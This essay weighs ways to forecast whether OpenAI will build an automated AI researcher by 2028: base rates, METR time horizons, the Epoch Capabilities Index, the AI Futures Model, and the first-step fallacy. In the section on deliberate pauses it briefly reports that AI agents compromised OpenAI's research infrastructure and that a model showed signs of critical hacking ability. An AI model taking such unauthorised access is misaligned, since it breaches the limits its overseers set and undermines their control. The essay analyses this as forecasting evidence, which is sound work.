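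Large computing projects have a record of delays and overspending. In *Overspend?*, Budzier and Flyvbjerg (2013) analysed 1,355 public-sector IT projects, which cost $130 million and lasted 35 months on average. The typical project kept to its budget but took 24% longer than planned. OpenAI gave itself 29 months, from October 2025 to March 2028, to build an automated researcher. A typical delay would push that date back seven months, to October 2028. A forecaster therefore has some reason to think that OpenAI could build what it promised and still miss its deadline.

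In *The Empirical Reality of IT Project Cost Overruns*, Flyvbjerg, Budzier and colleagues (2022) examined 5,392 IT projects and found that cost overruns follow a power law, in which most are fairly small but a few are enormous. In a blog post on this kind of research, Percival reports that 18% of IT projects go more than 50% over budget, and that those projects go over by 453% on average. Percival also gives a tail parameter of 0.92, which implies that slightly more than half of the overruns that pass any high threshold go on to pass twice that threshold. A project that is already far over budget may therefore still go much further over.

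### Two earlier AI programmes

Drugs and government IT systems are very different from an attempt to automate research. Two large AI programmes of the 1980s are closer comparisons, and both had public milestones.

Japan's Ministry of International Trade and Industry began the ten-year Fifth Generation Computer Systems project in 1982. It planned to build parallel computers designed for logical inference, as the basis for machines that could reason from stored knowledge and converse in ordinary language. The project met much of its hardware plan. Its engineers built a working sequential inference machine in the early years, and by 1992 they had parallel machines with hundreds of processors and peak speeds above 100 million logical inferences per second, the lower end of their target range. But the project was still far from its broader goal. Ordinary commercial computers had improved so quickly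 that hardly anyone wanted the special machines, and the ministry gave the software away.

DARPA, the American military's research agency, started its Strategic Computing programme in 1983 and spent about $1 billion on it over ten years. It wanted machine intelligence that would drive a vehicle, assist a fighter pilot and help commanders manage a battle. The vehicle passed its first public road-following demonstration in 1985, and later drove itself as far as 4.5 kilometres along a paved road at up to 10 kilometres an hour. It never became the cross-country scout DARPA had planned. DARPA stopped work on the vehicle in the late 1980s and moved on to a broader effort in high-performance computing. The programme produced useful technology, but not the machine intelligence DARPA wanted.

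So both programmes reached real milestones but failed at their broad goals. With a uniform prior, zero successes in two cases gives an estimated 25% chance of success, with a 95% range from 1% to 71%. Two cases are very little evidence. The success criterion matters here too, because someone who judged the Fifth Generation project only on whether it built fast parallel inference machines would count it as a success.

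Adding cases can also change the forecast. IBM's Deep Blue beat the world chess champion in 1997, and DeepMind's AlphaGo beat one of the world's best Go players in 2016. Counting both as successes makes two successes in four programmes and raises the forecast to 50%. Adding early machine translation and the first promises of self-driving cars would lower it again. People remember the famous triumphs and disappointments, so a list made from memory is a poor sample of AI programmes in general.

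By the time OpenAI announced its intern, its agents were already doing useful work for its researchers every day, whereas the vehicle could only follow a road slowly. A forecaster can use this difference to move up from 25%, but should not also use it to exclude the two older programmes from the reference class, because that would count it twice.

### Stopping by choice

Strategic Computing's vehicle project ended because its sponsor stopped funding it, not because it had reached a technical limit. A drug company can also end a programme after a trial that met its objectives, perhaps because the market looks too small, and Wong and colleagues count this as a failure to advance. A base rate from such records already includes the chance of deliberate cancellation. A forecaster who lowers it to allow for cancellation counts the same risk twice, unless cancellation is more likely now than it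 was for the earlier programmes.

For AI it might be, because developers have begun to delay work for safety reasons. OpenAI, for example, paused training for two weeks in the summer of 2026. On 20 July, after discovering that agents had compromised its research infrastructure, the company shut down the service that ran its training environments, then restored it with much tighter restrictions. On 7 August it restricted its Astra model further, after early signs that the model might have critical hacking abilities.

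In the following week, OpenAI cut the computing power for reinforcement learning on Astra-class models by 59%. But it gave 17% more to other models, which offset about 85% of the reduction. A month later the company announced that it had its research intern, on schedule. A pause on one model can therefore delay a programme by less than the length of the pause.

Anthropic chose a longer delay, of at least six weeks. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (30 November 2026), its chief executive Dario Amodei announced that the company had put off pretraining its next model until January to improve security and alignment. (Pretraining is the long first stage of training, in which a model learns from a huge body of data.) Amodei said no incident had prompted the delay, and smaller-scale research continued. If OpenAI now stopped all work on its automated researcher for six weeks, it would lose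 nearly a tenth of the time left before March 2028.

A forecaster can account for deliberate delays by estimating the chance of success with and without a long pause. Suppose OpenAI has a 25% chance of meeting its goal if it takes no long pause, and a 10% chance if it pauses for six months in total. If the forecaster gives the long pause a 30% chance, the overall chance of success is 0.7 × 25% + 0.3 × 10%, or 20.5%. Governments could also impose a delay on the company. Kahn reported that Pachocki has called for mandatory safety rules. Old records provide little evidence of how likely either kind of delay is, so this part of the forecast depends mainly on current politics and on what the companies do next.

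### How much depends on the class

Even drug development, with tens of thousands of cases, has no single base rate. Wong and colleagues found that 3.4% of cancer drug programmes reached approval, compared with 33.4% for vaccines against infectious diseases. The rate also varies by period. In Vivo's *Why Are Clinical Development Success Rates Falling?* gives 6.7% for drugs entering Phase 1, based on 10,954 programmes between 2014 and 2023. *Need for NAMs* collects 60 partly overlapping estimates of drug failure rates from 25 publications, with samples ranging from 58 compounds to 21,143.

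The method of counting can matter just as much. Wong and colleagues got 13.8% by following whole programmes from start to finish. When they estimated the chance of passing each phase from the transitions they could observe, and multiplied the results, the same database gave 6.9%. Some approved drugs had no recorded trial for one of the phases, and each gap made a phase look harder to pass than it was. Multiplying the estimated chances of passing each step of an AI programme could understate its chance of success in the same way if the records are incomplete.

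For an AI programme the spread is wider still:

| Reference class | Share that succeeded | What counts as success |
|---|---|---|
| Cancer drugs, 2000–2015 | 3.4% | Approval |
| All drugs, 2014–2023 | 6.7% | Approval |
| All drugs, 2000–2015 | 13.8% | Approval |
| Fifth Generation and Strategic Computing | 25% (0 of 2, uniform prior) | Meeting the broad goal |
| The same two, with Deep Blue and AlphaGo | 50% (2 of 4, uniform prior) | Meeting the broad goal |
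| ARPA-E projects | 94% | Not ending early |

The last row clearly measures the wrong thing, but the others are harder to dismiss. Critics argue from this that the outside view just repeats the inside view, because a forecaster who already feels optimistic can pick a class with a high success rate. The criticism has some merit. Forecasters can reduce this bias by choosing the class before they look up how its members ended, and by choosing it for features that plausibly affect success, such as whether anyone has shown that the goal is possible. No rule settles which class to use, because very similar cases are usually few and large classes usually include many less similar ones.

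A forecaster who can't decide on one reference class can use several and give each a weight. Davidson does this with his priors. He sets the initial weights by intuition, then shifts them towards the priors that best predicted the record so far. Milestones can shift the weights too. Suppose a forecaster thinks an AI programme is equally likely to resemble a drug or a conventional engineering project. The drug has a 66% chance of passing its first stage and a 14% chance of succeeding overall. For the engineering project, those chances are 95% and 60%. Either must pass the first stage to succeed. The starting forecast of success is the average of 14% and 60%, or 37%.

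If the programme passes the milestone, the weight on the engineering class rises from 50% to 59%, because engineering projects pass more often. The forecast rises from 37% to 46%, which is 37% divided by the 80.5% average chance of passing. A forecast based only on the drug class would now be 21%, and one based only on the engineering class would be 63%. The choice of class therefore still changes the forecast by 42 points, compared with the nine points that passing the milestone added to the combined forecast.

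## Third view: place the milestone on a measured trend

When a milestone marks a point on a quantity that grows steadily, such as the length of task an AI system can finish, forecasters who follow trends would rather measure the quantity. They think multiplying steps and counting past cases both lose useful information by recording only whether a programme reached the milestone. A company that meets a September target in June is probably doing better than one that meets it on the last day, and a company that misses by a week is hardly worse off than one that just makes it.

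For example, suppose AI systems can now finish two-hour tasks, and this length doubles every four months. A company promises sixteen-hour tasks by next September, a year from now, which matches the trend. Its final goal requires AI that can finish 2,000-hour tasks, about a year of full-time work. On the same trend, that will take 28 months from September, but the company has promised it in 24. If the errors in such forecasts follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of ten months, the company has a 34% chance of meeting its final deadline.

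If it reaches the milestone in September, the chance stays at 34%, because the forecaster expected exactly that. If it gets there in June, there are two possible explanations:

- The company had one lucky jump and the old trend continues from there. The final goal then also comes three months sooner, and the chance rises to 46%.
- The trend itself is faster. Three doublings took nine months instead of twelve, so the remaining seven should take 21 months instead of 28. The final goal comes ten months sooner, and the chance rises to 73%.

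A series of measurements can show which explanation is right, which an early milestone can't do. OpenAI set only one dated step before its 2028 goal, but new models come out every few weeks and anyone with access can test them.

### METR's time horizon

The best-known measure of this kind comes from METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley that evaluates AI systems. A time horizon is the length of task, measured in human working time, that an AI system completes with a given success rate. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains how its staff estimate one. They collect self-contained tasks that a computer can score, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. They pay skilled professionals to attempt most of the tasks and average the times of those who succeed. Then each AI system tries every task several times, and METR fits a curve to the results:

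P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here t is the time a person needs for the task, h is the 50% time horizon, and β controls how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. If h is 16 hours and β is 1, the system succeeds at 80% of 4-hour tasks, 50% of 16-hour tasks and 20% of 64-hour tasks. Its 80% time horizon is therefore 4 hours.

A two-hour horizon refers to tasks that would take a person two hours, and AI agents usually finish them much faster. The system's chance of success also varies widely among tasks of that length. When GPT-5 had a horizon of a little over two hours, it always succeeded at about a third of the tasks of roughly that length, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. The human times come from people who are new to the project, so an employee who knows the code might need far less time.

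*Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) lists horizons of about 30 seconds for the model behind the original ChatGPT, four minutes for GPT-4 in March 2023, 40 minutes for o1 in December 2024, and three hours for GPT-5 in August 2025. Claude Opus 4.6 reached about twelve hours in February 2026. Over the whole period from 2019 to 2025, the horizon doubled roughly every seven months, but since 2024 it has doubled about every three or four months.

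Measurements become unreliable for the most capable models, because METR needs tasks that those models can't do and has been running out of them. When Claude Mythos Preview's time horizon passed sixteen hours in the spring, The Decoder reported that only five of METR's 228 tasks were that long. METR (2026) had timed people on five of the 31 tasks that take eight hours or more, and estimated the times for the rest. For Opus 4.6, the 95% interval ran from 5 to 66 hours. If the time horizon doubles every four months, that range spans 15 months of progress.

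Reasonable choices in the analysis also change the estimates more for the strongest models. METR (2026) found that leaving out tasks with public solutions cut the estimated 50% horizon for Opus 4.6 from twelve hours to about seven. METR also tried altering the data so that the model never failed a task shorter than fifteen minutes. This change only improved the model's record, but it lowered the 50% horizon to nine hours because the fitted curve could fall more steeply.

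*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 20 November 2026) updated METR's measurements with a new set of tasks, including much longer ones and some that are more open-ended. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) puts the horizon of recent models such as GPT-6 Astra at about a work week, doubling every 3.6 months. That is tenfold growth each year, the same rate that *METR Time Horizons* had calculated after METR's January update. That essay predicted that growth would slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning took up a large share of computing power and companies could no longer expand it so quickly, but no slowdown had appeared by November.

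### The Epoch Capabilities Index

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), produced by Epoch AI, combines scores from many benchmarks, which are standard sets of test questions or tasks. It doesn't use data on how long tasks take people. Each model gets one number for its ability, and each benchmark gets one for its difficulty and another for how sharply it separates strong models from weak ones. Epoch AI chooses the numbers that best reproduce the actual scores. The index can compare two models that were never tested on the same benchmark, as long as other models' scores link the benchmarks they were tested on.

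The scale has no natural unit, so Epoch AI set it by giving Claude 3.5 Sonnet a score of 130 and GPT-5 a score of 150. In *The Epoch Brief* of 11 November 2026, Epoch gave Claude Fable 5.2 a score of 174, five points above the previous best. Within a week, Epoch found that GPT-6.2 Astra had roughly tied that score. The best score has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024.

Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* cites a rule of thumb that a gain of five ECI points corresponds to one doubling of METR's 80% horizon. At 14 points a year, the horizon would double about every 4.3 months, which is close to METR's own figure. The agreement is mildly reassuring, but both measures rely mostly on tasks with answers that are easy to check. ECI also has less evidence about the best models, because a benchmark no longer separates them once they get nearly everything right on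 it. Their scores then depend on the few hard tests that remain.

### From a trend to a date

If a quantity doubles at a steady rate, the time it takes to reach a target is:

time = doubling time × log2(target / current)

The logarithm counts the doublings still needed. Going from sixteen hours to 2,000 hours means multiplying by 125, which is almost exactly seven doublings. The table gives the wait in months, for two steady rates and for a trend that speeds up:

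| Target | Doubling every 4 months | Doubling every 5.5 months | First doubling takes 4 months, each later one 10% less |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 hours (1 work-year) | 28 | 38 | 21 |
| 20,000 hours (10 work-years) | 41 | 57 | 26 |
| 250,000 hours (125 work-years) | 56 | 77 | 31 |

Making the target ten times longer adds 13 months if the doubling time stays at 4 months, and 18 if it stays at 5.5. Slowing the doubling time from 4 months to 5.5 adds 10 months to the first target. The choice of threshold matters about as much as the rate, but people argue far more about the rate, probably because they can measure it. Nobody has measured the length of task an AI system must be able to finish before it can replace a programmer.

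In the last column, the choice of target matters much less, because the doublings get shorter so quickly that infinitely many of them would fit into 40 months. Forecasters call such a trend superexponential. Kokotajlo, who leads the AI Futures Project, a research group that forecasts AI progress, thinks the horizon will eventually grow like this. He argues that if an AI system can one day outperform people at tasks of every length, its horizon has to become infinite at some date. One reader on the AI Futures Project blog replied that an AI system could be superhuman with a finite horizon, since no programmer works for 200 years. Chess programs passed the best players long ago and kept improving. Kokotajlo accepted that a steady exponential with a lower target was also a reasonable view, and noted that users of his group's model can choose it.

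The same formula gives a rough forecast for OpenAI's 2028 goal. Starting from a 40-hour work week and doubling every 3.6 months, the 50% horizon would reach about 870 hours in sixteen months. That is five months of full-time work, longer than the three-month project in the earlier sample test, but the system would succeed at projects of that length only half the time. If the 80% horizon is a quarter as long, it would be under six weeks, which is too short for the test. If the trend holds, whether OpenAI passes would therefore depend on how reliable the system has to be.

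### The AI Futures Model

The AI Futures Project is best known for *AI 2027*, a scenario published in April 2025 in which AI takes over AI research within a few years. In December 2025 the group replaced the forecasting model behind it with the AI Futures Model. Its first milestone is the Automated Coder, an AI system so good that the leading AI company would rather lose all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. The original version worked out when this would happen as follows:

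1. Take the current time horizon and its doubling time from METR's data.
2. Relate the horizon to effective compute, which is the computing power used in training, adjusted for better methods. If a new method gives the same ability for a tenth of the computing power, it multiplies effective compute by ten.
3. Decide what horizon an Automated Coder needs. Kokotajlo chose three years at 80% success, and his co-author Eli Lifland chose 125 years.
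4. Extend the relationship to find the effective compute at which AI systems reach that horizon.
5. Simulate how quickly effective compute grows, and note the date when it gets there.

Forecasting the horizon from effective compute allows for changes in the horizon's growth rate, which a straight line drawn against calendar time can't include. If companies run short of chips, effective compute grows more slowly and the horizon should too. If AI systems speed up research, both should grow faster.

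The simulation models a loop in which human engineers and AI agents write code, researchers use it to run experiments, and the experiments lead to better training methods. These methods raise effective compute, so the next AI systems can do more of the coding. Once coding is fully automated, the simulation covers the automation of research taste (skill at choosing experiments and learning from them), and then the acceleration that might result from automating both. The authors run the simulation many times with different values for the uncertain inputs to get a spread of dates. Since August 2026 they have made clear that these dates assume nobody slows down on purpose, so a forecaster has to account for a deliberate slowdown separately.

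### What moved the forecasts

The group has revised its forecasts repeatedly, and new data explains only part of the movement:

| Update | Forecast | New data | New modelling or judgement |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | Full coding automation 3 to 5 years later than in the April 2025 model | Little | Less help from AI before coding is fully automated |
| April 2026 | Automated Coder: Kokotajlo from late 2029 to mid 2028, Lifland from early 2032 to mid 2030 | Results for three new models | METR's new task set; a lower target for Kokotajlo |
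| August 2026 | Automated Coder: Kokotajlo November 2027, Lifland January 2030 | Staff surveys and company revenue | Two new ways to estimate when coding is automated |
| November 2026 | Superhuman AI Researcher: probably in 2027 | METR's study of Anthropic | Simple extrapolations; simulations filtered to match the study |

In December, the forecasters pushed the date back by years, mostly because they had become less optimistic about how much partly automated coding would speed up research. METR had measured steady growth throughout 2025, so the trend gave little reason for such a long delay. The later date did not mean that AI was slowing down.

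AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) lists the reasons for the April change. Kokotajlo shortened his doubling time from 5.5 months to 4 and cut the required horizon from three years to one, because Opus 4.6 had impressed him. Opus 4.6 had an 80% horizon of a little over an hour. Under the simple formula, going from one hour to three work-years takes 69 months at the old rate and 50 at the new one, and lowering the target to one year cuts that to 44. Roughly three quarters of the reduction therefore came from the rate and one quarter from the target. The full model gives earlier dates because it includes acceleration.

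Only part of the faster rate came from progress in AI. When METR enlarged its task set in January, the doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131, mostly because METR had remeasured many of the same models with different tasks. Its estimates for two old versions of GPT-4 dropped by 35% and 57%, while its estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55%, which made the trend line steeper.

By August, the authors had lost some faith in the horizon as a guide to full automation, because they couldn't agree on the right target or on how superexponential the trend was. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, added two other measures. One was the revenue of the leading AI company, which had grown about tenfold for every 15 ECI points. The other, which they preferred, was coding uplift, meaning how many times faster AI makes a company's software engineers. An uplift of 1 means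 no help at all, so they assumed that uplift minus 1 grows exponentially:

time = doubling time × log2((target uplift − 1) / (current uplift − 1))

Kokotajlo put the current uplift at 2, the target at 20 and the doubling time at five months. The doubling applies to the uplift minus 1, which must grow from 1 to 19. That requires log2(19), or about 4.2 doublings, which takes 21 months and points to May 2028. The target is easier to defend than a horizon of one year or 125 years, but the current uplift is in doubt. Anthropic's staff estimated in a survey that AI made them four times as fast, whereas a METR study had found an uplift of only 1.04 to 1.2, which METR thought was too low. With the other inputs unchanged, reaching the target would take 13 months if the current uplift is 4 and 33 months if it is 1.2.

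All three measures gave similar dates, which Kokotajlo took as a reason for more confidence. It is a fairly weak reason, because he chose the inputs for all three and each measure depends on the same recent run of strong models. If that run proves unusual, all three forecasts will be too early.

The November revision followed a surprising finding by METR researchers, who had spent eleven weeks at Anthropic. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) gives their central estimate that Anthropic's models were improving 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 2.8, and their guess that AI itself caused about 80% of the acceleration. On those figures, AI alone would have raised the pace to about 1.7 times the old one. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) admitted in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that even their most aggressive forecast from August had given less than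 a 4% chance to an AI-driven speed-up that large by November.

They all now expect a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows down. Roughly, this means a company would rather have only AI researchers than the world's best human team with no AI. That is a harder test than OpenAI's 2028 goal, so the forecast implies a better than even chance that some company could build an automated researcher by March 2028. Zvi's *Quickly, There's No Time* reports that Lifland's previous median was around 2030. Zvi puts the chance for 2027 somewhat below 50%, and thinks many people were belatedly reacting to what Anthropic and OpenAI had been saying for months.

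To reach the new forecast, the authors kept only the simulated futures in which AI had sped up progress by about 1.7 times by November. Half of these had a Superhuman AI Researcher by February 2027. Also requiring a speed-up of 1.2 times in May gave later dates, because it implied slower growth between the two months. Simple extrapolations gave dates from mid 2027 to mid 2028. Filtering simulations this way applies Bayes' rule and is a sound way to use new evidence if the model is right.

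But a result that was very unlikely under a model is also evidence against the model. Suppose a forecaster was 90% sure of the model in August, and thinks a better model would have given the November result a 30% chance, compared with the old model's 4%. The weights are then 0.9 × 0.04 = 0.036 for the old model and 0.1 × 0.30 = 0.030 for the better one, so confidence in the old model falls from 90% to about 55%. The filtered forecast should get only that much weight. Lifland and colleagues looked for mistakes in their model but reached no firm conclusions.

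The measurement could be wrong too. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR considered most useful, and Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) quotes a sceptic who wrote that the report "is missing too much". METR warned that the index behind the 1.9 covers tasks that are easy to check, and that progress before the acceleration may have been unusually slow. METR was confident that faster growth in computing power was not the cause, but Naam cites an analysis by the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who found that increased spending and other inputs seem to explain much of the acceleration.

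### Whether the trend leads to the goal

A trend can continue perfectly and still be weak evidence about whether the programme will reach its final goal. Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, argues that METR's tasks are too artificial, and its sample of human testers too small and biased, to support any conclusion about whether AI will replace workers. Marcus, in *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, objects that 50% success is a low bar and that the graph covers only software. METR's November update added some support for this worry. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR asked models to design new tests of AI ability, which an automated researcher would have to do well, and its staff judged none of the designs useful.

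Naam compares the benchmarks with records of real work inside AI companies. He estimates that AI succeeds 80% of the time on tasks of about nine minutes at Google and sixteen minutes at OpenAI. Extrapolating METR's horizon from ECI scores gives a horizon 33 times as long as his estimate for OpenAI. Part of the gap comes from how task length is measured, since an expert who knows the project may finish a METR task up to ten times faster than METR's testers did. But Naam thinks the gap is much too large for this to explain all of it, and that it is growing.

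Trend-followers reply that a constant gap only delays the date. A factor of 33 is about five doublings, or 20 months at a four-month rate. METR found similar exponential growth in other fields, though from very different starting points. In Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* (2026), Ryan Greenblatt estimated that the 50% horizon was about 20 times longer than METR's figure on software tasks that are easy and cheap to check, and two or three times shorter on typical tasks inside AI companies. The second gap did not seem to be growing quickly. Greenblatt also thought that AI judgement was improving more slowly than other skills, but he raised his estimate of the chance of fully automated AI research by the end of 2028 from about 15% to nearly 30%.

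If the gap is growing, the reply fails. Suppose the goal requires 80% success on 2,000-hour tasks. Reaching that from Naam's sixteen minutes takes 51 months if task length on real work doubles every four months, as it does on the benchmark, and 103 months if it doubles every eight.

OpenAI's figures support both sides, depending on the success rate chosen. TechRadar's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* reports that between March and October, unaided success rose from 23% to 46% on two-to-four-hour tasks and from 13% to 35% on four-to-eight-hour ones. Fitting METR's curve to these four numbers gives a 50% horizon that grew from about 50 minutes to a little over two hours, doubling about every five months. The 80% horizon grew only from about 13 minutes to 16. Four numbers are little data for fitting a curve, and the 80% figures lie well outside the range of the data. Still, the results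 suggest that OpenAI's agents had become much better at long tasks without becoming much more reliable on short ones, so a forecaster has to decide which of the two an automated researcher needs more.

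## Fourth view: early success says little about the hardest part

A trend measured on tasks that a computer can score is weak evidence about tasks that a computer can't score. Some forecasters extend this doubt to milestones in general. They think a company usually finishes and announces the parts it knows how to do, and still faces the part nobody knows how to do. If the hardest part decides whether the programme succeeds, and the early milestones don't test it, reaching those milestones should barely change the forecast.

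### The first-step fallacy

The logician Yehoshua Bar-Hillel, who worked on machine translation in the 1950s, called the mistake the first-step fallacy. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, a critic of AI since the 1960s, adopted the phrase for the belief that AI researchers have been moving along a continuum towards true AI since their earliest programs, so that every improvement counts as progress. His brother Stuart, an engineer, compared this to claiming that the first monkey to climb a tree was making progress towards landing on the moon.

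*Why AI is Harder Than We Think* (Mitchell, 2021) lists the same mistake first among four fallacies that make AI researchers overconfident. Its examples are the chess computer Deep Blue, IBM's Watson, and OpenAI's early language model GPT-3. People had hailed each as a step towards general AI.

The monkey comparison mixes two objections. An early step may be necessary but so easy that nearly every programme completes it, including those that later fail. Or it may not lead towards the goal at all, as climbing trees does not lead to the moon. Either way, the likelihood ratio is close to 1. If every successful programme must pass the step and 95% of failing programmes pass it too, the ratio is 1/0.95, or about 1.05, and passing it raises a programme's chance of success from 10% to 10.5%. If the step does not lead towards the goal, successful and failing programmes reach it equally often, so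 the ratio is exactly 1, however impressive the achievement.

Missing an easy step is much stronger evidence than reaching it. If 99% of the programmes that will succeed reach it on time, compared with 95% of those that will fail, the likelihood ratio for a miss is 0.01/0.05, or 0.2. That cuts a 10% chance of success to about 2%. A sceptic about milestones can therefore consistently lower their forecast sharply when a company misses one, even if they barely raise it when a company reaches one.

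It is hard to know in advance which steps are easy. Mitchell describes Moravec's paradox, the roboticist Hans Moravec's observation that computers could play checkers like adults but couldn't perceive and move like one-year-olds. Researchers had been judging difficulty by what people find hard. The paradox is a good reason not to be too impressed by a machine that wins at Go. But it is also a reason to doubt anyone who feels sure which remaining part is the hardest, since the part that seems hardest to researchers may turn out to be easy for a machine.

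GPT-3, which is on Mitchell's own list, looks like a real step by December 2026, because OpenAI's research agents run on its much larger and better trained successors. Someone who treated it as no evidence at all in 2021 would have underestimated its importance considerably.

### When any part may be impossible

*Moonshots, Monkeys, and Pedestals* (Smirnov, Tsetlin and Zorc, 2026) analyses a project with several parts, all of them necessary. Each part is feasible with probability p. While people work on a feasible part, they have a constant chance of completing it in any short period, and they take 1/λ years on average. No amount of work will complete an infeasible part.

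Nobody in this model ever learns outright that a part is infeasible. They only see time pass. The chance that a part is feasible but still unfinished after t years of work is p·e^(−λt), and the chance that it is infeasible is 1 − p. Bayes' rule then gives:

P(feasible | unfinished after t years) = p·e^(−λt) / (1 − p + p·e^(−λt))

Suppose a part has a 50% chance of being feasible and, if feasible, would take a year on average to finish. Out of 100 such parts, 50 are feasible, and people finish about 43 of those within two years. Only seven of the 57 unfinished parts are feasible, so the chance that an unfinished part is feasible has dropped to 12%. If feasible parts took four years on average, that chance would drop only to 38% after two years, so people who expected slow work have less reason to lose hope.

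Suppose a programme needs two independent parts to succeed, an easy one with a 95% chance and a hard one with a 20% chance. Its overall chance of success is 19%. Finishing the easy part first raises that to 20%, whereas finishing the hard part first would raise it to 95%. A company can announce either result as "the first of our two milestones".

The forecast can fall even in a year when the company announces a success. Suppose one team finishes the easy part while another spends the year on the hard part, which would take a year on average if it is feasible. If the second team has no results by December, the chance that the hard part is feasible falls from 20% to about 8%, and the chance that the whole programme succeeds falls from 19% to 8%.

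A deadline lowers the figure further, because a feasible part may still be finished too late. The chance of finishing within s more years is the current probability that the part is feasible times 1 − e^(−λs). With sixteen months left, the 8% becomes about 6%.

The model leaves out partial progress, which trend-followers would say is the best evidence. A team whose agents now pick a promising experiment 40% of the time, up from 20%, hasn't finished anything, but it has learned more than a team that is stuck. The calculation also assumes that success at the easy part is no evidence about the hard part, which is wrong if both share a cause, such as a talented team.

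### Which part to attempt first

Astro Teller, who runs Google's X laboratory, popularised the example of a project to train a monkey to recite Shakespeare while standing on a pedestal. Teller advises starting with the monkey, because the pedestal is useless if nobody can train the monkey. People are tempted to build the pedestal first because their boss can see the progress. If programmes followed Teller's advice, their early milestones would be very informative, because a programme that announced one would already have done the hard part.

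Smirnov and colleagues found that the advice is only sometimes right. If people get one attempt at each part, they should start with the part with the highest chance of failure per dollar. Suppose training the monkey costs $10 million and has a 20% chance of working, while the pedestal costs $1 million and has a 95% chance. The chance of failure per million dollars is 0.08 for the monkey and 0.05 for the pedestal, so the monkey comes first. If the pedestal costs only $500,000, its figure rises to 0.10 and it should come first, because trying it could reveal early and cheaply that the project will fail.

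When work continues over time and the uncertainty is about feasibility, the best plan is to work on one part until it is finished or the whole project no longer looks worthwhile. Switching to another part after a long failure isn't worthwhile, because every part is necessary and the project now looks less promising than it did at the start.

For moonshots, meaning projects whose reward is enormous compared with their costs, the paper's answer is nearly the opposite of Teller's. A manager should begin with whichever part would be quickest to complete if it is feasible. If two parts would take equally long, the one less likely to be feasible goes first. Because the reward is so large, the manager will hardly ever give up, so the order mainly affects how soon the work resolves doubts about feasibility. The manager should therefore often build the pedestal first, unless everyone is already certain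 that it can be built.

This gives the sceptics some support. A company trying to build an automated AI researcher has a huge amount to gain, so it could sensibly begin with skills that agents learn quickly, such as running a specified experiment. Forecasters should therefore expect the early milestones of even a well-run moonshot to be fairly easy, and shouldn't accuse the company of avoiding the hard part.

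### Machine translation and self-driving cars

In January 1954, Georgetown University and IBM demonstrated a computer that translated more than sixty Russian sentences into English, with a vocabulary of 250 words and six grammar rules. Léon Dostert, who led the Georgetown side, thought machines might be translating in important fields within three to five years. Bar-Hillel became convinced that fully automatic, high-quality translation was impossible. In 1960 he gave the example "The box was in the pen," said of a child's toy box that the child has just found. A translator has to know that a toy box fits in a playpen but not in a writing pen, and Bar-Hillel didn't believe anyone could give a machine all the knowledge of that kind it would need.

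In 1966 an American government advisory committee, ALPAC, found that machine translation was slower, less accurate and twice as expensive as human translation, and most American funding for it ended. From the late 1980s, IBM researchers tried having programs learn from large collections of translated text instead of following rules written by linguists. Google moved its translation service to neural networks in 2016. Current language models handle the pen example without trouble.

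Self-driving cars also had early successes. In 1995, a Carnegie Mellon vehicle steered itself for about 98% of a drive across the United States, while people worked the accelerator and brakes. In 2005, five driverless vehicles finished a 132-mile desert course set by DARPA, and Google started its own programme in 2009. Mitchell collects some of the forecasts that followed. In 2016, Business Insider expected ten million self-driving cars by 2020, and in 2019 Elon Musk promised more than a million fully self-driving Teslas within about a year. Neither forecast came true. Coping with the rare, strange situations that a human driver handles without much thought proved harder than driving on an ordinary road.

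Many of the programmes closed. Uber sold its self-driving unit in 2020, Argo AI shut down in 2022, and General Motors stopped funding Cruise's robotaxis in 2024. But Google's programme, now called Waymo, opened a driverless service to the public in Phoenix in 2020. By spring 2025 it was providing more than 250,000 paid rides a week.

The sceptics were therefore right to doubt nearly all the programmes but wrong to doubt that the two goals could be reached. The 1954 demonstration should hardly have raised a forecaster's estimate of the chance that the Georgetown team would deliver useful translation by 1959. Whether anyone would eventually do so was a separate question, and Bar-Hillel was badly wrong to be confident that no one would. Waymo is a partial exception to the programmes' record of failure, since some of its early engineers had built cars for the DARPA races. It succeeded, but years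 late and only in certain cities.

The feasibility formula helps explain the mistake about goals. Twelve years of disappointing results between 1954 and 1966 were good evidence against translation by hand-written rules. A method that learns from examples is a different part, with its own p and λ, and nobody had yet spent twelve years on it. Faster computers and more text also raised λ, so a year without success in the 1950s should be weaker evidence than one today.

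A first step can also be in the right direction even if its supporters greatly underestimate how much work remains. In 1958 the New York Times reported that the US Navy expected Frank Rosenblatt's perceptron, a simple learning machine, to lead to a computer that would walk, talk and be conscious of its existence. In 1969 Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert showed that such machines could solve only very limited problems. Yet the perceptron was a forerunner of the deep neural networks behind almost all of today's AI.

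Two goals that people eventually reached are a biased sample of stalled goals. Mitchell also mentions housekeeping robots, which companies have promised for decades and still haven't made good enough for ordinary homes. The history is a reason not to treat a stalled goal as impossible, but it doesn't show that most stalled goals will be reached.

Sceptics also have to update when somebody overcomes the obstacle they named. Dreyfus thought the great unexpected obstacle was common sense, and Mitchell agreed. Imagine a sceptic who gives a programme a 10% chance of success, a 72% chance of failing for lack of common sense, and an 18% chance of failing for other reasons. If the programme's systems then acquire common sense, the chance of success should rise to 0.10/0.28, or about 36%. A sceptic who finds a new obstacle and stays at 10% has either changed their mind about the other problems or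 didn't really believe common sense was such a likely cause of failure. It would help if sceptics wrote down in advance what they think the hardest part is, just as companies should write down their milestones.

### What OpenAI's agents can do

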